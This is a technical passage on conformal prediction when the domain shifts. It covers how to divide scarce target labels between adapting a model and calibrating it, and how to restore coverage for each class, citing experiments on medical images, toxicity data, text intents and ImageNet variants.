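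Several records from one patient or site can make a threshold unreliable. In the earlier example of 50 image patches from two slides, suppose each slide supplies 25 patches and all patches from one slide have the same score. The 46th of the 50 scores is then the higher of two values, and a patch from a third slide scores no higher than that with probability 2/3 instead of the intended 90%. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent records by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per patient and ρ is the correlation between two records of one patient. Five records from each of ten patients with ρ = 0.5 give a factor of 3, so the 50 records are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. Recomputing the threshold with one patient left out at a time reveals the problem, because the threshold jumps when few patients determine it. If the predictor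 will be used on new patients, labelling one random record from each of many patients is better than labelling many from a few.

A related error is to calibrate on units that the model has already seen in training. Lawal and colleagues tested this on simulated aircraft engines, each with a long series of readings. When they calibrated on whole engines kept out of training, plain split conformal prediction covered 96% of readings from new engines, against a 95% target. When they drew calibration rows at random, so that the same engines supplied both training and calibration data, coverage fell to 90% overall, and from 90% to 78% in the worst band of remaining engine life. The intervals were also about a quarter narrower, which would have looked like an improvement. A hospital that contributed training images can have the same problem if it recalibrates on the same patients.

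If the domain keeps drifting, a sample that was representative at first goes out of date. The same benchmark includes a roadside sensor that estimates carbon monoxide, trained and calibrated before December 2004 and used from then on. Conformal intervals covered 93% to 97% of held-out readings from the earlier months, but from December to March their monthly coverage was between 86% and 93%. Coverage dropped with the change of season and stayed low. Nothing in the autumn data predicted the drop, and only labels from after the change could have revealed it.

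When drift is gradual, plotting the scores in order of arrival can reveal a trend, and the team can recalibrate on a moving window of recent labels. A smaller window makes coverage vary more, so shortening it from 100 labels to 50 is worthwhile only if drift in the older 50 does more harm than the extra variation.

### Recalibration experiments on text and toxicity data

In *Conformal Predictor for Improving Zero-shot Text Classification Efficiency*, Choubey, Bai and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that sort texts into categories for which they have had no training examples. These classifiers are slow because they run once per category, so the researchers first used a lighter model with conformal prediction to discard unlikely categories. They then varied the size of the calibration set. On HWU64, a collection of requests to conversational agents with 64 possible intents, coverage fell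 below the target with 200 to 1,000 calibration examples and matched it with 1,500 or more, though at a 99% target the gap was negligible at every size.

The rank argument implies that average coverage is at or above the target for any number of labels, so a shortage of labels alone cannot explain a consistent gap. If each size was tested on a single draw, an unlucky draw could explain it, and nested samples would carry the same bad luck across sizes. With 200 labels, coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points at an 80% target but only 0.7 points at 99%, which fits the small gap at the 99% target. The result is therefore weak evidence that recalibration needs 1,500 labels.

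The same experiment also tested calibrating on other text collections, which would require no target examples. None of the four alternatives, including one that pooled four other datasets, reached the target coverage across the range of error rates. A borrowed calibration set was usable only at a very low error rate, where the prediction sets were larger than those calibrated on HWU64's own data.

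The study treats the zero-shot model's choice as the "true" label, which suits the purpose of speeding up that model. This is a poor fit for users who want the sets to contain the intent a human would assign, since the model's choice matched the human label on only 49% of HWU64 requests. The method also includes only categories that score strictly below the threshold. With a score based on shared words, the sets were empty on the intent datasets when the permitted error rate exceeded about 50%, so coverage fell to zero. Ties at the threshold are a probable cause, and including categories that score exactly at the threshold prevents ties from emptying the sets.

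Two studies of toxicity models replaced the calibration data with newer measurements without retraining the models. *Assessing the calibration in toxicological in vitro models with conformal prediction* (Morger, Svensson and colleagues, 2021) used Tox21, a public collection of chemicals tested on 12 toxicity endpoints and released in three parts. The study trained on the first part, recalibrated on the second and tested on the third. *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance* (Morger, Garcia de Lomana and colleagues, 2022) sorted 12 datasets from ChEMBL, a public database of drug activity, by publication year. It also applied models trained on public data to compounds that the chemical company BASF had tested for liver toxicity and, with the micronucleus test, for chromosome damage.

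Both studies aimed for 80% coverage in a two-class task, with a separate threshold for each class. They combined 20 models by taking the median of their p-values, a step that has no exact coverage guarantee. The table gives average coverage on the test compounds and the share of prediction sets with exactly one label, because a set with both labels always contains the correct one but doesn't help the chemist choose between them.

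| Test compounds | Calibration data | Coverage | Sets with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21, last part | original | 69% | 72% |
| Tox21, last part | about 250 from the middle part | 79% | 51% |
| Tox21, last part | random half of the last part | 82% | 50% |
| ChEMBL, newest | original | 56% | 83% |
| ChEMBL, newest | older update, about 500 | 73% | 79% |
| ChEMBL, newest | newer update, about 500 | 76% | 74% |
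| ChEMBL, newest | both updates, about 1,000 | 77% | 73% |
| BASF, liver toxicity | original | 47% | 89% |
| BASF, liver toxicity | 90 earlier BASF compounds | 82% | 38% |
| BASF, micronucleus | original | 50% | 94% |
| BASF, micronucleus | about 200 earlier BASF compounds | 74% | 40% |

Recalibration improved coverage every time, with the model and its training data unchanged. Whether coverage reached the target depended more on where the labels came from than on how many there were. In Tox21, the two new calibration sets had about 250 and 275 compounds. Calibrating on the random half of the test data brought coverage to 82%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point across the 12 endpoints. Calibrating on the middle part brought it to 79%, but the standard deviation was five points, so some endpoints remained well off target.

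In ChEMBL, doubling the labels from about 500 to about 1,000 raised coverage by one point, and it stayed below 80%. With 500 labels, coverage at an 80% target has a standard deviation of 1.8 points in one dataset and much less in an average over 12, so chance does not explain a shortfall of three to seven points. The chemistry had changed between the update sets and the newest compounds. For the oestrogen receptor, the newer update set worked clearly better, and its compounds were also more similar to the test compounds. For the serotonin transporter, the older set worked better, so a more recent sample was not always a closer match.

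The liver result is the strongest evidence for using a small sample, since 90 labels raised coverage from 47% to 82%. But the test set contained only 50 compounds, 15 of them toxic, so the measured coverage is uncertain by several points. Recalibration also did not make the predictions useful again. Only 38% of the sets contained a single label, and those labels were right about half the time. Coverage reached its target because most of the other sets contained both labels. The study suggests that the public and in-house data may disagree about what counts as toxic, since they come from different tests and species. Recalibrating on in-house labels fits the threshold to the company's definition, but the model still reflects the public one.

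For the micronucleus test, coverage recovered to 88% for compounds that cause damage but only to 61% for harmless ones. The calibration set held about 70 harmless compounds, enough for most thresholds to give coverage within about five points of the target, so the gap again suggests that the earlier in-house compounds differ from the later ones. Both toxicity studies removed compounds whose repeated entries had conflicting labels, so the figures leave out some of the compounds that are hardest to label consistently.

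None of these experiments measured how coverage recovers with each added label after a sudden change of conditions. Lawal and colleagues, whose benchmark used no target labels, list this as an open question for engineering data and propose the carbon monoxide sensor as a test case. If the new conditions stayed the same, the rank argument would be enough to determine average coverage. In a real deployment, the team first has to notice the change, and conditions may change again while it collects labels. Sensor readings are also far from independent, and 50 consecutive hourly values cover only about two days of weather.

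## Dividing scarce labels between adapting the model and calibrating it

For liver toxicity, recalibrating on 90 of BASF's own compounds restored coverage, but most prediction sets then contained both "toxic" and "non-toxic". Getting smaller sets at the same coverage requires a model that fits the new domain better, and improving the model also takes labels. Once a label has been used to fit the model, its score is no longer valid for ordinary calibration. A team with 50 target labels therefore has to divide them between fitting and calibration, or choose a method that uses each label for both without losing the coverage guarantee.

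### Why fitting and calibrating on the same labels undercovers

Suppose the team adapts its image classifier by storing the 50 labelled target images. For any input, the adapted classifier finds the most similar stored image and gives that image's label a probability of 0.99. The team then computes calibration scores on the same 50 images. Each image is most similar to itself, so its true label gets a probability of 0.99 and a score of 0.01. The threshold is therefore 0.01, so every prediction set contains exactly one class. If the most similar stored image has the right label for 70% of new images, coverage is 70% rather than the target of 90%.

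The rank argument fails here because the fit used the labels of the 50 labelled images but not the label of the next one. The labelled images therefore get lower scores than new images.

Few adapters memorise their data this completely, but any fit has the same effect to some degree. Suppose a model predicts a quantity, and the team corrects it by fitting ten coefficients to the 50 labels. The best possible correction would leave normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Least squares also fits some of the random error in the 50 labels, so the errors on those cases have a standard deviation of about 0.89. On new cases, the inaccuracy of the coefficients adds to the random error and raises the standard deviation to about 1.12. A 90% threshold set on the 50 fitted errors then covers only about 81% of new cases. With 500 labels it would cover about 89%, so the shortfall is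 largest when labels are few, as they are in a new domain.

### Splitting the labels

The simplest valid remedy is to adapt the model on a random subset of the labels and calibrate on the rest. The adapted model is fixed before the team computes any calibration score, so all the earlier guarantees hold, including the calibration-conditional one. The n in their formulas is now the number of calibration labels only.

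An even split is often a poor choice. With 50 labels and a 90% target, it leaves 25 for calibration, so the threshold is the 24th smallest score, average coverage is 92.3%, and the prediction sets are larger than necessary. Calibrating on 29 labels instead gives an average coverage of 90% under the ordinary rule and leaves 21 for adaptation. Twenty-nine is also the fewest calibration labels that can guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence.

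Whether 21 labels are enough depends on how much the adapter has to learn. Suppose the old model's errors in the new domain have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a correction with five coefficients can reduce this to 1 at best. Fitting the correction to 21 labels gives about 1.15, which makes the intervals about 23% narrower. With ten coefficients the standard deviation is 1.41, hardly an improvement. With 15 it is 2.0, and the intervals are a third wider than if the team had left the model alone and calibrated on all 50 labels. Average coverage is about 90% in every case, so only the width changes.

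### Using every label for both jobs

Full conformal prediction avoids the split by treating the new case like the labelled ones. For each candidate answer, the team temporarily adds the new input to the labelled data with that answer as its label, refits the adapter on all 51 examples, and scores them all with the refitted adapter. The candidate enters the prediction set if its score is no higher than the 46th smallest of the other 50. When the candidate is the true answer, the 51 examples are exchangeable. If the fitting procedure ignores the order of the data, their scores are exchangeable too, and coverage is at least 90%.

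This protects coverage even with the adapter that memorises images. With each candidate label, the new image is its own nearest neighbour, so all 51 scores equal 0.01 and every class enters the set. Overfitting therefore makes the sets too large under full conformal prediction, whereas it would have made them unreliable if the labels had been naively reused.

The method needs one fit per class for every new case, so 1,000 images with four classes need 4,000 fits. For a numerical answer, the team has to try a grid of values or use an algebraic shortcut, which exists only for some simple models. The guarantee is also only marginal, for the reasons Bian and Barber give.

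Jackknife+ takes less computation. The team fits the adapter 50 times, each time leaving out one labelled example, and scores the omitted example. For a new input, it scores each candidate with all 50 adapters and counts how often the candidate's score exceeds the omitted example's. It rejects the candidate if this happens at least 46 times. Each comparison is fair because the adapter was fitted on neither case. But the 50 comparisons use different adapters and don't form one ranking, so the guarantee is weaker. Barber, Candès and colleagues proved in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2021) that coverage is at least 1 − 2α, or 80% at a 90% target. CV+, which omits a group of examples at a time, has a slightly weaker bound.

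The table compares the options for 50 labels, a 90% target and 1,000 new images with four classes.

| Method | Labels in each fit | Calibration scores | Guaranteed average coverage | Number of fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | 0 | 50 | 90% | 0 |
| Split, 21 and 29 | 21 | 29 | 90% | 1 |
| Full conformal | 50 and the candidate | 50 | 90% | 4,000 |
| Jackknife+ | 49 | 50 | 80% | 50 |
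| CV+, five groups | 40 | 50 | about 65% | 5 |

Barber and colleagues found that jackknife+ and CV+ usually cover close to the target in practice, so the last two rows describe worst cases. But a team that must guarantee 90% coverage can't rely on what usually happens. Meta-learning can make the refitted models more accurate when related tasks are available.

### Light adapters on frozen features

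Refitting a large network thousands of times is impractical, but refitting a small layer on top of one can take little compute. Vision-language models suit this approach. They learn from captioned images and turn both images and phrases into vectors. To classify an image, they compare its vector with the vector for each class name. This requires no labelled examples but often works poorly in specialised fields. An adapter adjusts the class vectors and leaves the network frozen.

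*Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) uses an adapter that takes very little compute to fit. The adapter sets each class vector to the class's text vector plus the sum of the vectors of its labelled images, so the text counts for less as labels accumulate and the fit needs no iterative training. On a skin dataset with 16 classes and 30,000 test images, full conformal prediction took about 30 milliseconds per image. A conventionally trained adapter would have needed at least 2.8 seconds per image, or about 23 hours for the whole test set.

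They tested the method on nine tasks in histology, retinal imaging and chest X-rays, with between 4 and 19 classes each. With 16 labelled images per class, or 64 to 304 labels per task, adaptation raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average. Fitting and calibrating on the same labels made the prediction sets smaller but pushed coverage below the target. Full conformal prediction kept average coverage at the target, with sets up to 27% smaller than those from calibrating the unadapted model. They didn't test a method that splits the labels, so it's unclear how much of the gain a simple split would have achieved.

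On some of the datasets, even the unadapted model missed its coverage target. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that the test images came from different patients than the labelled sample, and that the labelled sample had equal numbers of each class but the test data did not.

*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) extends full conformal prediction to tasks with many classes. Its procedure first discards unlikely classes, then applies full conformal prediction to the rest, dividing the permitted error between the two stages. The variance of its coverage was about 30% lower than with split conformal prediction, roughly the reduction that 40% more calibration labels would bring. With one large vision-language model, the median prediction set was 31% smaller. However, the fast solver is less accurate than iterative training, so split conformal prediction with a slower and better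 fit could produce smaller sets on some tasks. For tens or a few hundred classes, full conformal prediction without the first stage may be preferable.

### Adapting on unlabelled inputs

A team can also adapt the model without labels and then use every label for calibration. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2024) gives the condition under which this is valid. The adaptation may use the source data and the pooled inputs of the calibration and test cases, as long as reordering the pool doesn't change the result. The calibration and test scores are then exchangeable, so the ordinary threshold has its usual marginal guarantee. A poor adaptation widens the intervals but doesn't reduce average coverage.

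Their simulation compares this approach with splitting the labels. The source domain has 5,000 labelled examples. The target domain has 75 labelled examples and 75 test examples, whose inputs are a distorted version of the source inputs. One method keeps the source model unchanged. Another ignores the source data and divides the 75 labels equally between fitting a new model and calibrating it. The third aligns the source data with the 150 target inputs using optimal transport, a technique for matching one distribution to another, and calibrates on all 75 labels. All three methods reached the intended coverage, and the third gave much more accurate intervals. The distortion was smooth and one-dimensional, which makes alignment far easier than it would be for medical images.

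Because the scores share an adaptation step, they are exchangeable but not independent, so the calibration-conditional guarantee no longer applies. Gazin and colleagues instead bound the share of test cases in a batch whose prediction sets miss the correct answer. If no scores are tied, this share follows the same distribution for any data and any valid adaptation. With 75 calibration cases, 75 test cases and a 90% target fixed in advance, there is at least an 80% chance that no more than 10 of the 75 sets (13%) miss the answer. A second bound holds for all targets at once, so the user may choose the interval width after seeing the results. It is much looser at these sample sizes, allowing about 30% of answers to be missed instead of 13%.

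*Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) applies a similar idea to the same nine medical tasks. The method adjusts the class vectors on the calibration and test images together, to make individual predictions more confident while keeping the overall mix of predicted classes close to that of the calibration labels. With 16 labels per class and a 90% target, coverage was 89.4% without adaptation and 89.8% with it. Adaptation reduced the average set from 4.00 to 3.30 classes and added about one second of computation. The gain is smaller than the 27% from full conformal prediction, which Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest when there are few classes or plenty of computing power.

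Strictly, this method does not meet Gazin's condition, because it takes the class mix from the calibration labels but not the test labels. The measured coverage suggests that such a coarse summary does little harm. Another method, TransCLIP, covered only 72.6% of cases in the same experiment, with sets averaging 2.16 classes. Coverage could not fall that far if the adaptation treated the calibration and test images identically and the two groups were exchangeable. Either TransCLIP handles the two groups differently, or it magnifies differences between them that barely affect the unadapted model. A team that adapts on unlabelled inputs should therefore check that its software treats both groups the same way before relying on the coverage guarantee.

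### Audited conformal prediction

A team can use some of its labels to learn where the classifier fails instead of correcting it. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) randomly split the target labels into two halves. They train an audit model on one half to predict whether the fixed classifier's top answer is correct, using the input and signals such as the classifier's confidence, and calibrate on the other half. Predicting these errors is usually easier than learning the classes again.

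The main version rebuilds the classifier's probabilities. If the audit model estimates a 60% chance that the top answer is correct, that class gets a probability of 0.6, and the other classes share the remaining 0.4 according to the classifier's past mistakes. Ordinary calibration then provides its usual marginal guarantee. The prediction sets become larger on inputs where the audit model predicts errors.

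The table gives results at a 90% coverage target for two datasets. One is a five-class simulation in which 10% of cases have random labels. The other is CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with severely altered contrast in 10% of them. Each cell gives the average set size, then the coverage of hard cases, which are those the fixed classifier is likely to get wrong. Overall coverage was between 89% and 91% throughout.

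| Data | Target labels | Fixed classifier | Audited | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200 | 1.24, 45% | 1.91, 67% | 3.78, 81% |
| Simulation | 500 | 1.21, 45% | 1.79, 78% | 2.64, 70% |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 1.19, 45% | 1.76, 84% | 2.42, 68% |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1.21, 47% | 1.75, 87% | 2.26, 70% |
| Photographs | 200 | 1.97, 49% | 3.90, 85% | 9.14, 91% |
| Photographs | 500 | 1.94, 44% | 3.74, 86% | 7.27, 80% |
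| Photographs | 1,000 | 1.92, 45% | 3.68, 86% | 6.39, 80% |
| Photographs | 2,000 | 1.93, 46% | 3.53, 89% | 5.59, 81% |

Recalibrating the fixed classifier met the overall target but covered fewer than half of the hard cases at every sample size. More labels did not help, because a single threshold can't distinguish hard cases from easy ones. Auditing substantially raised coverage of the hard cases, even with 200 labels. But it made the average set about 40% to 55% larger in the simulation and nearly twice as large on the photographs. On the photographs, the sets for easy cases grew from 1.5 to 2.9 classes with 200 labels.

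The comparison with retraining provides little evidence about light adapters. The retrained classifier had the same architecture as the original but was trained on only half of the target labels, so with 200 labels, a full image network was trained on 100 photographs. Its prediction sets contained nine of the ten classes. The simulation also favours auditing, because the random labels depend on one input feature that an audit model can detect.

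Another version keeps the classifier's own probabilities and sets separate thresholds for cases that the audit model rates as reliable or unreliable. This guarantees 90% coverage within the audit model's groups. Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage of the truly unreliable cases can fall below the target by up to (1 + α) times the share of all cases put in the wrong group, divided by the share that is truly unreliable. If 10% of cases are unreliable and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, the guarantee for the unreliable cases drops from 90% to 68%. On the photographs, with 2,000 labels, this version covered 70% of the hard cases with an average set size of 2.71.

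On tumour images from CAMELYON17, with 90% of cases from the original hospital and 10% from another, auditing also improved coverage of unreliable cases, with sets about as large as the fixed classifier's. The smallest sample in these experiments was 200 labels, split evenly between the audit model and calibration. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model may be hard to train with very few labels, especially when half of them have to go to calibration. They suggest leave-one-out or cross-validation methods to avoid the split, but have not tested them.

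## Restoring coverage for every class

On the HAM10K skin images, a single threshold met the overall target but covered melanoma too rarely. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without any change of domain. At a 90% target, average coverage was 89.8%, but the prediction sets included the correct label for 99.2% of flamingo images and only 50.8% of water jug images. The average weights each class by its frequency, so a class that makes up 1% of cases can lose all its coverage and lower the average by less than one percentage point.

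### A separate threshold for each class

The standard remedy, called classwise or Mondrian calibration, sets each class's threshold using only the labelled cases of that class. Average coverage of each class is then at least 90% if its labelled cases are exchangeable with its future cases. This guarantee doesn't depend on class frequencies, so the team can collect equal numbers of each disease, even though that would bias a single shared threshold.

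Each class now needs at least nine labels of its own for a 90% target, and a class with fewer appears in every prediction set. A class with ten labels gets its largest score as the threshold, and Ding and colleagues calculate an 11% chance that its coverage is below 80%. If a team calibrates 100 classes with ten labels each, about 11 will have coverage below 80%, and the team can't tell which from the calibration scores.

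### Thresholds from source labels

A team often has hundreds of source labels per class, so it could set the separate thresholds on source data and use them in the new domain. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, by Weijia Han, Lisha Qu and colleagues, tests this on six changes of domain. Three involve NTU-60, which contains recordings of 60 human actions, and change the people, the camera views or the sensor. The different sensor is the one used for N-UCLA, a dataset that shares five of the actions. The other three add pixel noise to the CIFAR-100 photographs, move from clip art to photographs of everyday objects (Office-Home), and move from sketches to photographs (DomainNet).

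Each table cell gives the result for one shared source threshold, then for separate source thresholds. The target coverage is 90%, and "weakest tenth" is the average coverage of the worst-covered 10% of classes.

| Change of domain | Classes | Average coverage | Weakest tenth | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-60, new people | 60 | 88%, 88% | 74%, 81% | 70%, 77% | 3.9, 4.7 |
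| NTU-60, new views | 60 | 92%, 93% | 83%, 90% | 80%, 88% | 4.2, 5.2 |
| NTU-60 to N-UCLA | 5 | 50%, 49% | 0%, 0.1% | 0%, 0.1% | 0.7, 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, noise | 100 | 84%, 82% | 56%, 71% | 39%, 67% | 2.6, 3.6 |
| Office-Home | 65 | 98%, 97% | 82%, 89% | 19%, 86% | 1.6, 3.3 |
| DomainNet | 345 | 97%, 95% | 87%, 78% | 46%, 62% | 4.9, 13.9 |

Separate source thresholds for each class raised coverage of the weak classes in four of the six cases, but also made the sets larger. On Office-Home, a shared threshold covered only 19% of the worst class even though it covered 98% of examples overall. On N-UCLA, separate thresholds made almost no difference, and the sets averaged less than one class, so at least a fifth of them were empty. On DomainNet, the worst class improved, but the weakest tenth of classes lost about nine points of coverage and the sets nearly tripled in size. Han and colleagues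 found no statistic in the source thresholds that predicts which of these outcomes will occur.

### Why unlabelled target data cannot replace the labels

Unlabelled target inputs are usually plentiful, but in general they are not enough to restore coverage for every class. Han and colleagues prove this by constructing two scenarios that look identical without target labels but need different thresholds.

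Suppose a clinic has an unlimited supply of unlabelled skin images. Group A, 20% of the images, looks unfamiliar to the classifier, and the label "melanoma" gets a nonconformity score of at least 0.95 on every image in it. Group B is the rest. In the first scenario, melanomas make up 10% of all cases and are scattered at random through group B, where a threshold of 0.80 covers 90% of them. In the second, group B has the same melanomas, but every image in group A is also a melanoma. Two-thirds of all melanomas are then in group A, so the threshold must be at least 0.95 to cover 90% of them.

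The images, their scores for every candidate class and the source data are the same in both worlds, so a method without target labels produces the same prediction sets in both. To cover 90% of melanomas in the second world, it must include "melanoma" for at least 85% of group A, because (0.9 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 0.85. In the first world, these inclusions are all wrong and add 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17 classes to the average set. In general, if group A contains a share m of the images and a share θ of the class's cases in the second world, the wrong inclusions add m(θ − α)/θ classes to the average set. More unlabelled images would measure group A more precisely, but they would not show which world the clinic is in.

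The same argument applies to every other class that could account for group A. A rule that has to be safe in all these cases must list most classes for those images. Doula's result on average coverage has a similar consequence.

The proof allows any relation between source and target, so its conclusion no longer holds if the team can justify a restriction. If each kind of image keeps the same mix of diagnoses, source labels for images like those in group A reveal the diagnoses in group A. If only the class frequencies change, each class keeps its score distribution, so separate source thresholds remain valid. Han and colleagues simulated this second case with 10 and 60 classes, and the worst class had coverage of about 89%. When they instead reweighted the source scores, wrongly assuming a change in inputs, coverage for the worst class fell to between 80% and 87%. The proof rules out a guarantee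 of small, valid sets across all shifts, but a label-free method may still work on a particular shift.

### Guaranteeing all classes at once

With target labels, Han and colleagues do not need this restriction. Their procedure, called a target audit, does not train a model to predict errors, unlike the audited conformal prediction of Zhou and colleagues. It applies the earlier binomial rule to each of the K classes, with a failure probability of δ/(2K) instead of δ. If even the largest score of a class is too low for this stricter rule, the class gets an infinite threshold.

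The probability that at least one class has coverage below 90% is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, K × δ/(2K) = δ/2. With δ = 0.05, all classes simultaneously have at least 90% coverage with probability at least 97.5%. The other half of δ limits the risk that some threshold is much too high, which matters for the accuracy result below. A team that only needs coverage could use δ/K for each class, which for 60 classes lowers the minimum from 74 labels per class to 68.

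Replacing δ with δ/(2K) in the earlier formula gives the minimum number of labels for a finite threshold. The table compares this minimum with the ordinary rule's, at a 90% target and δ = 0.05.

| Classes K | Ordinary rule, labels in total | Target audit, labels per class | Target audit, labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 42 | 84 |
| 7 | 63 | 54 | 378 |
| 60 | 540 | 74 | 4,440 |
| 345 | 3,105 | 91 | 31,395 |
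| 1,000 | 9,000 | 101 | 101,000 |

The number of labels needed per class grows slowly, by about seven each time the number of classes doubles. The total grows mainly because every class needs its own sample. A clinic that needs a guarantee for melanoma and a looser one for everything else can treat the problem as two classes and label far fewer images.

Han and colleagues varied the number of target labels on NTU-60 with new people, repeating the draw of labels 200 times. With 19 target labels per class and the ordinary rule, the weakest tenth of classes had 75.7% coverage and the sets averaged 7.0 actions. Separate source thresholds, which needed no new labels, gave 79.3% and 4.6 actions. Target calibration overtook them at about 42 labels per class, or 2,520 in total. The source thresholds were stable because they came from roughly 334 examples per class, but they were slightly wrong for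 the new people. The target thresholds were right on average, but with 19 labels the coverage of a class has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and the weakest tenth consists mostly of classes with unlucky samples.

Even with the whole pool of target labels, coverage for the weakest tenth of classes reached only 83.6%. The smallest class had 161 labels for calibration and about 107 for testing. If every class had samples that small, chance variation in the calibration and test samples would produce about the same figure for a perfectly calibrated predictor, so the shortfall is not evidence of a failure.

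The joint guarantee makes the sets much larger. The audit's sets were 4.4 times as large as the ordinary rule's with 79 labels per class, 2.9 times as large with 99, and 2.25 times as large with 149. With 79 labels, the audit takes the largest score, which gives an average coverage of 98.8%, while the ordinary rule takes the 72nd smallest and gives 90%. With 149 labels, the audit takes the 146th smallest and averages 97.3%. Labelling 149 examples in each of the 60 classes would require nearly 9,000 labels in total.

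### The cost of accurate thresholds

A finite threshold can still be far too high. Han and colleagues find that the total number of labels needed to bring every class's threshold within ε of the lowest valid one grows in proportion to K ε⁻² log K, provided scores are reasonably dense near each threshold. Halving ε quadruples the labels needed, as it does for a single threshold. The factor K comes from each class having its own score distribution, and log K from requiring all the thresholds to be accurate at once. For example, keeping the coverage of all 60 classes between 90% and 95% with 95% confidence takes roughly 1,200 labels per class under the audit rule.

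To show that no other method of setting thresholds could do much better, the proof groups the classes into pairs and assigns each pair a hidden coin flip that decides which class has the higher threshold. The two thresholds differ by more than 2ε, so a method that gets every threshold right to within ε reveals every flip. With n labels from a pair, the chance of misjudging its flip is at least a constant times exp(−Cε²n), where C is another constant. Getting all K/2 flips right requires each error probability to be as low as about 1/K, so each pair needs a number of labels proportional to ε⁻² log K.

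This lower limit assumes that the team fixes the number of labels for each class in advance. It applies to thresholds, not total set size, so a method that uses fewer labels might still produce small sets. In 71 of 72 simulated settings, with up to 300 classes, the method needed between 0.8 and 2.2 times ε⁻² log(K/δ) labels per class to succeed 90% of the time.

The figures so far assume that the team can request a given number of cases from each class. In practice, it often labels cases as they arrive, so rare classes increase the number of labels needed. If a disease makes up 1% of cases, a clinic has to label about 7,400 on average to find 74 examples. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes with a quota of 91 labels each. With 31,395 labels and the most common class ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of the classes still had infinite thresholds. Making all the thresholds finite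 with 90% probability took about 184,000 labels, or about 1.5 times the average number needed to find 91 cases of the rarest class. If all classes were equally common, it would take 47,000.

Looking for rare cases only among those the model already assigns to the rare class leaves out the cases it misses. Those cases have the highest nonconformity scores, so the threshold would be too low. Existing records with confirmed diagnoses are a safer source, if the confirmed cases are typical of the disease.

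### ImageNet-Sketch: fifteen labels for each of a thousand classes

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated vision-language models on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 classes. Average coverage fell only from 90% to about 86%, but 10% to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst class had 0%. Chance cannot explain this, since a simulated predictor with 90% coverage for every class almost never put a class below 70% when each had 50 test images.

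Raising the overall coverage target did not help much. With a target of 99.9%, the CLIP model's prediction sets averaged 453 classes, but coverage for the worst class was still only 31%. Setting a separate threshold for each class on the source photographs left the worst class with zero coverage, although the sets grew from 27 to 45 classes. These thresholds were almost unrelated to those the sketches required, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.20.

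Only thresholds set on labelled sketches substantially raised coverage for the worst class, which reached 75% with all the available labels. Sharma and Dutta found that with five or fewer labels per class, every threshold was infinite, so every set contained all 1,000 classes. With ten per class, the worst class had coverage between 41% and 46%, and with 15, a total of 15,000 labels, it had about 53%. With ten or 15 labels per class, the sets averaged between 33 and 74 classes.

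These low figures are about what the beta distribution predicts for any model and any shift. With 15 labels, the threshold is the largest score, and the lowest true coverage among 1,000 classes is typically about 62%. If the 35 remaining images of each class serve as the test set, sampling error lowers the worst measured coverage to about 54%. The same calculation for ten labels gives 42%. The budget experiment is therefore weak evidence of how difficult sketches are, because the lowest coverage among 1,000 classes tends to be low whenever each class has only a few labels.

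The share of classes with clearly low coverage is more informative. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of 200 classes, the share of classes with coverage lower than chance would explain fell from 6.4% with ten labels per class to 0.7% with 30 labels per class, or 6,000 in total. Coverage for the worst class was still 67%.

### Sharing labels between similar classes

If several classes need about the same threshold, the team can pool their labels. Ding and colleagues call this clustered conformal prediction. They set aside part of the calibration data and summarise each class by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90% point. A standard clustering algorithm then groups classes with similar summaries. The method sets one threshold per group from the remaining data. Classes with too few labels for a summary get the overall threshold.

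This guarantees 90% average coverage for each group. The guarantee for a single class depends on how similar the scores of the group's classes are. If the share of scores below any given value differs by at most ε between classes in a group, each class has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. A difference of five percentage points lowers a 90% guarantee to 85%.

The table gives their ImageNet results with one minus the class probability as the score. Each cell shows the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, followed by the average set size.

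| Average labels per class | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Grouped classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2, 1.9 | 7.7, 354 | 4.9, 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2, 1.9 | 5.4, 23.0 | 3.9, 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3, 1.9 | 3.4, 5.1 | 3.1, 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2, 1.9 | 2.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.7 |

Grouping works best between about 20 and 75 labels per class. At 20, it brought classes closer to the target than a single threshold or a separate threshold for each class, with sets barely larger than those from a single threshold. When most classes have fewer than ten labels, Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold, because there is too little data to form groups. Their settings also aim for at least 150 calibration examples per group, so a team with a few hundred labels could form only one or two groups. Liu, Huang and Ong (2025) also object, in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, that grouping still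 divides the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) instead has each class borrow scores from similar classes, weighted by similarity.

All of these results assume that calibration and test data come from the same distribution. When Sharma and Dutta used ImageNet photographs to group classes and set thresholds, then tested on sketches, the worst class still had zero coverage, and average coverage was 83%, lower than the 86% from a single threshold. The shift changed which classes were hard, so classes that behaved alike on photographs no longer did on sketches.

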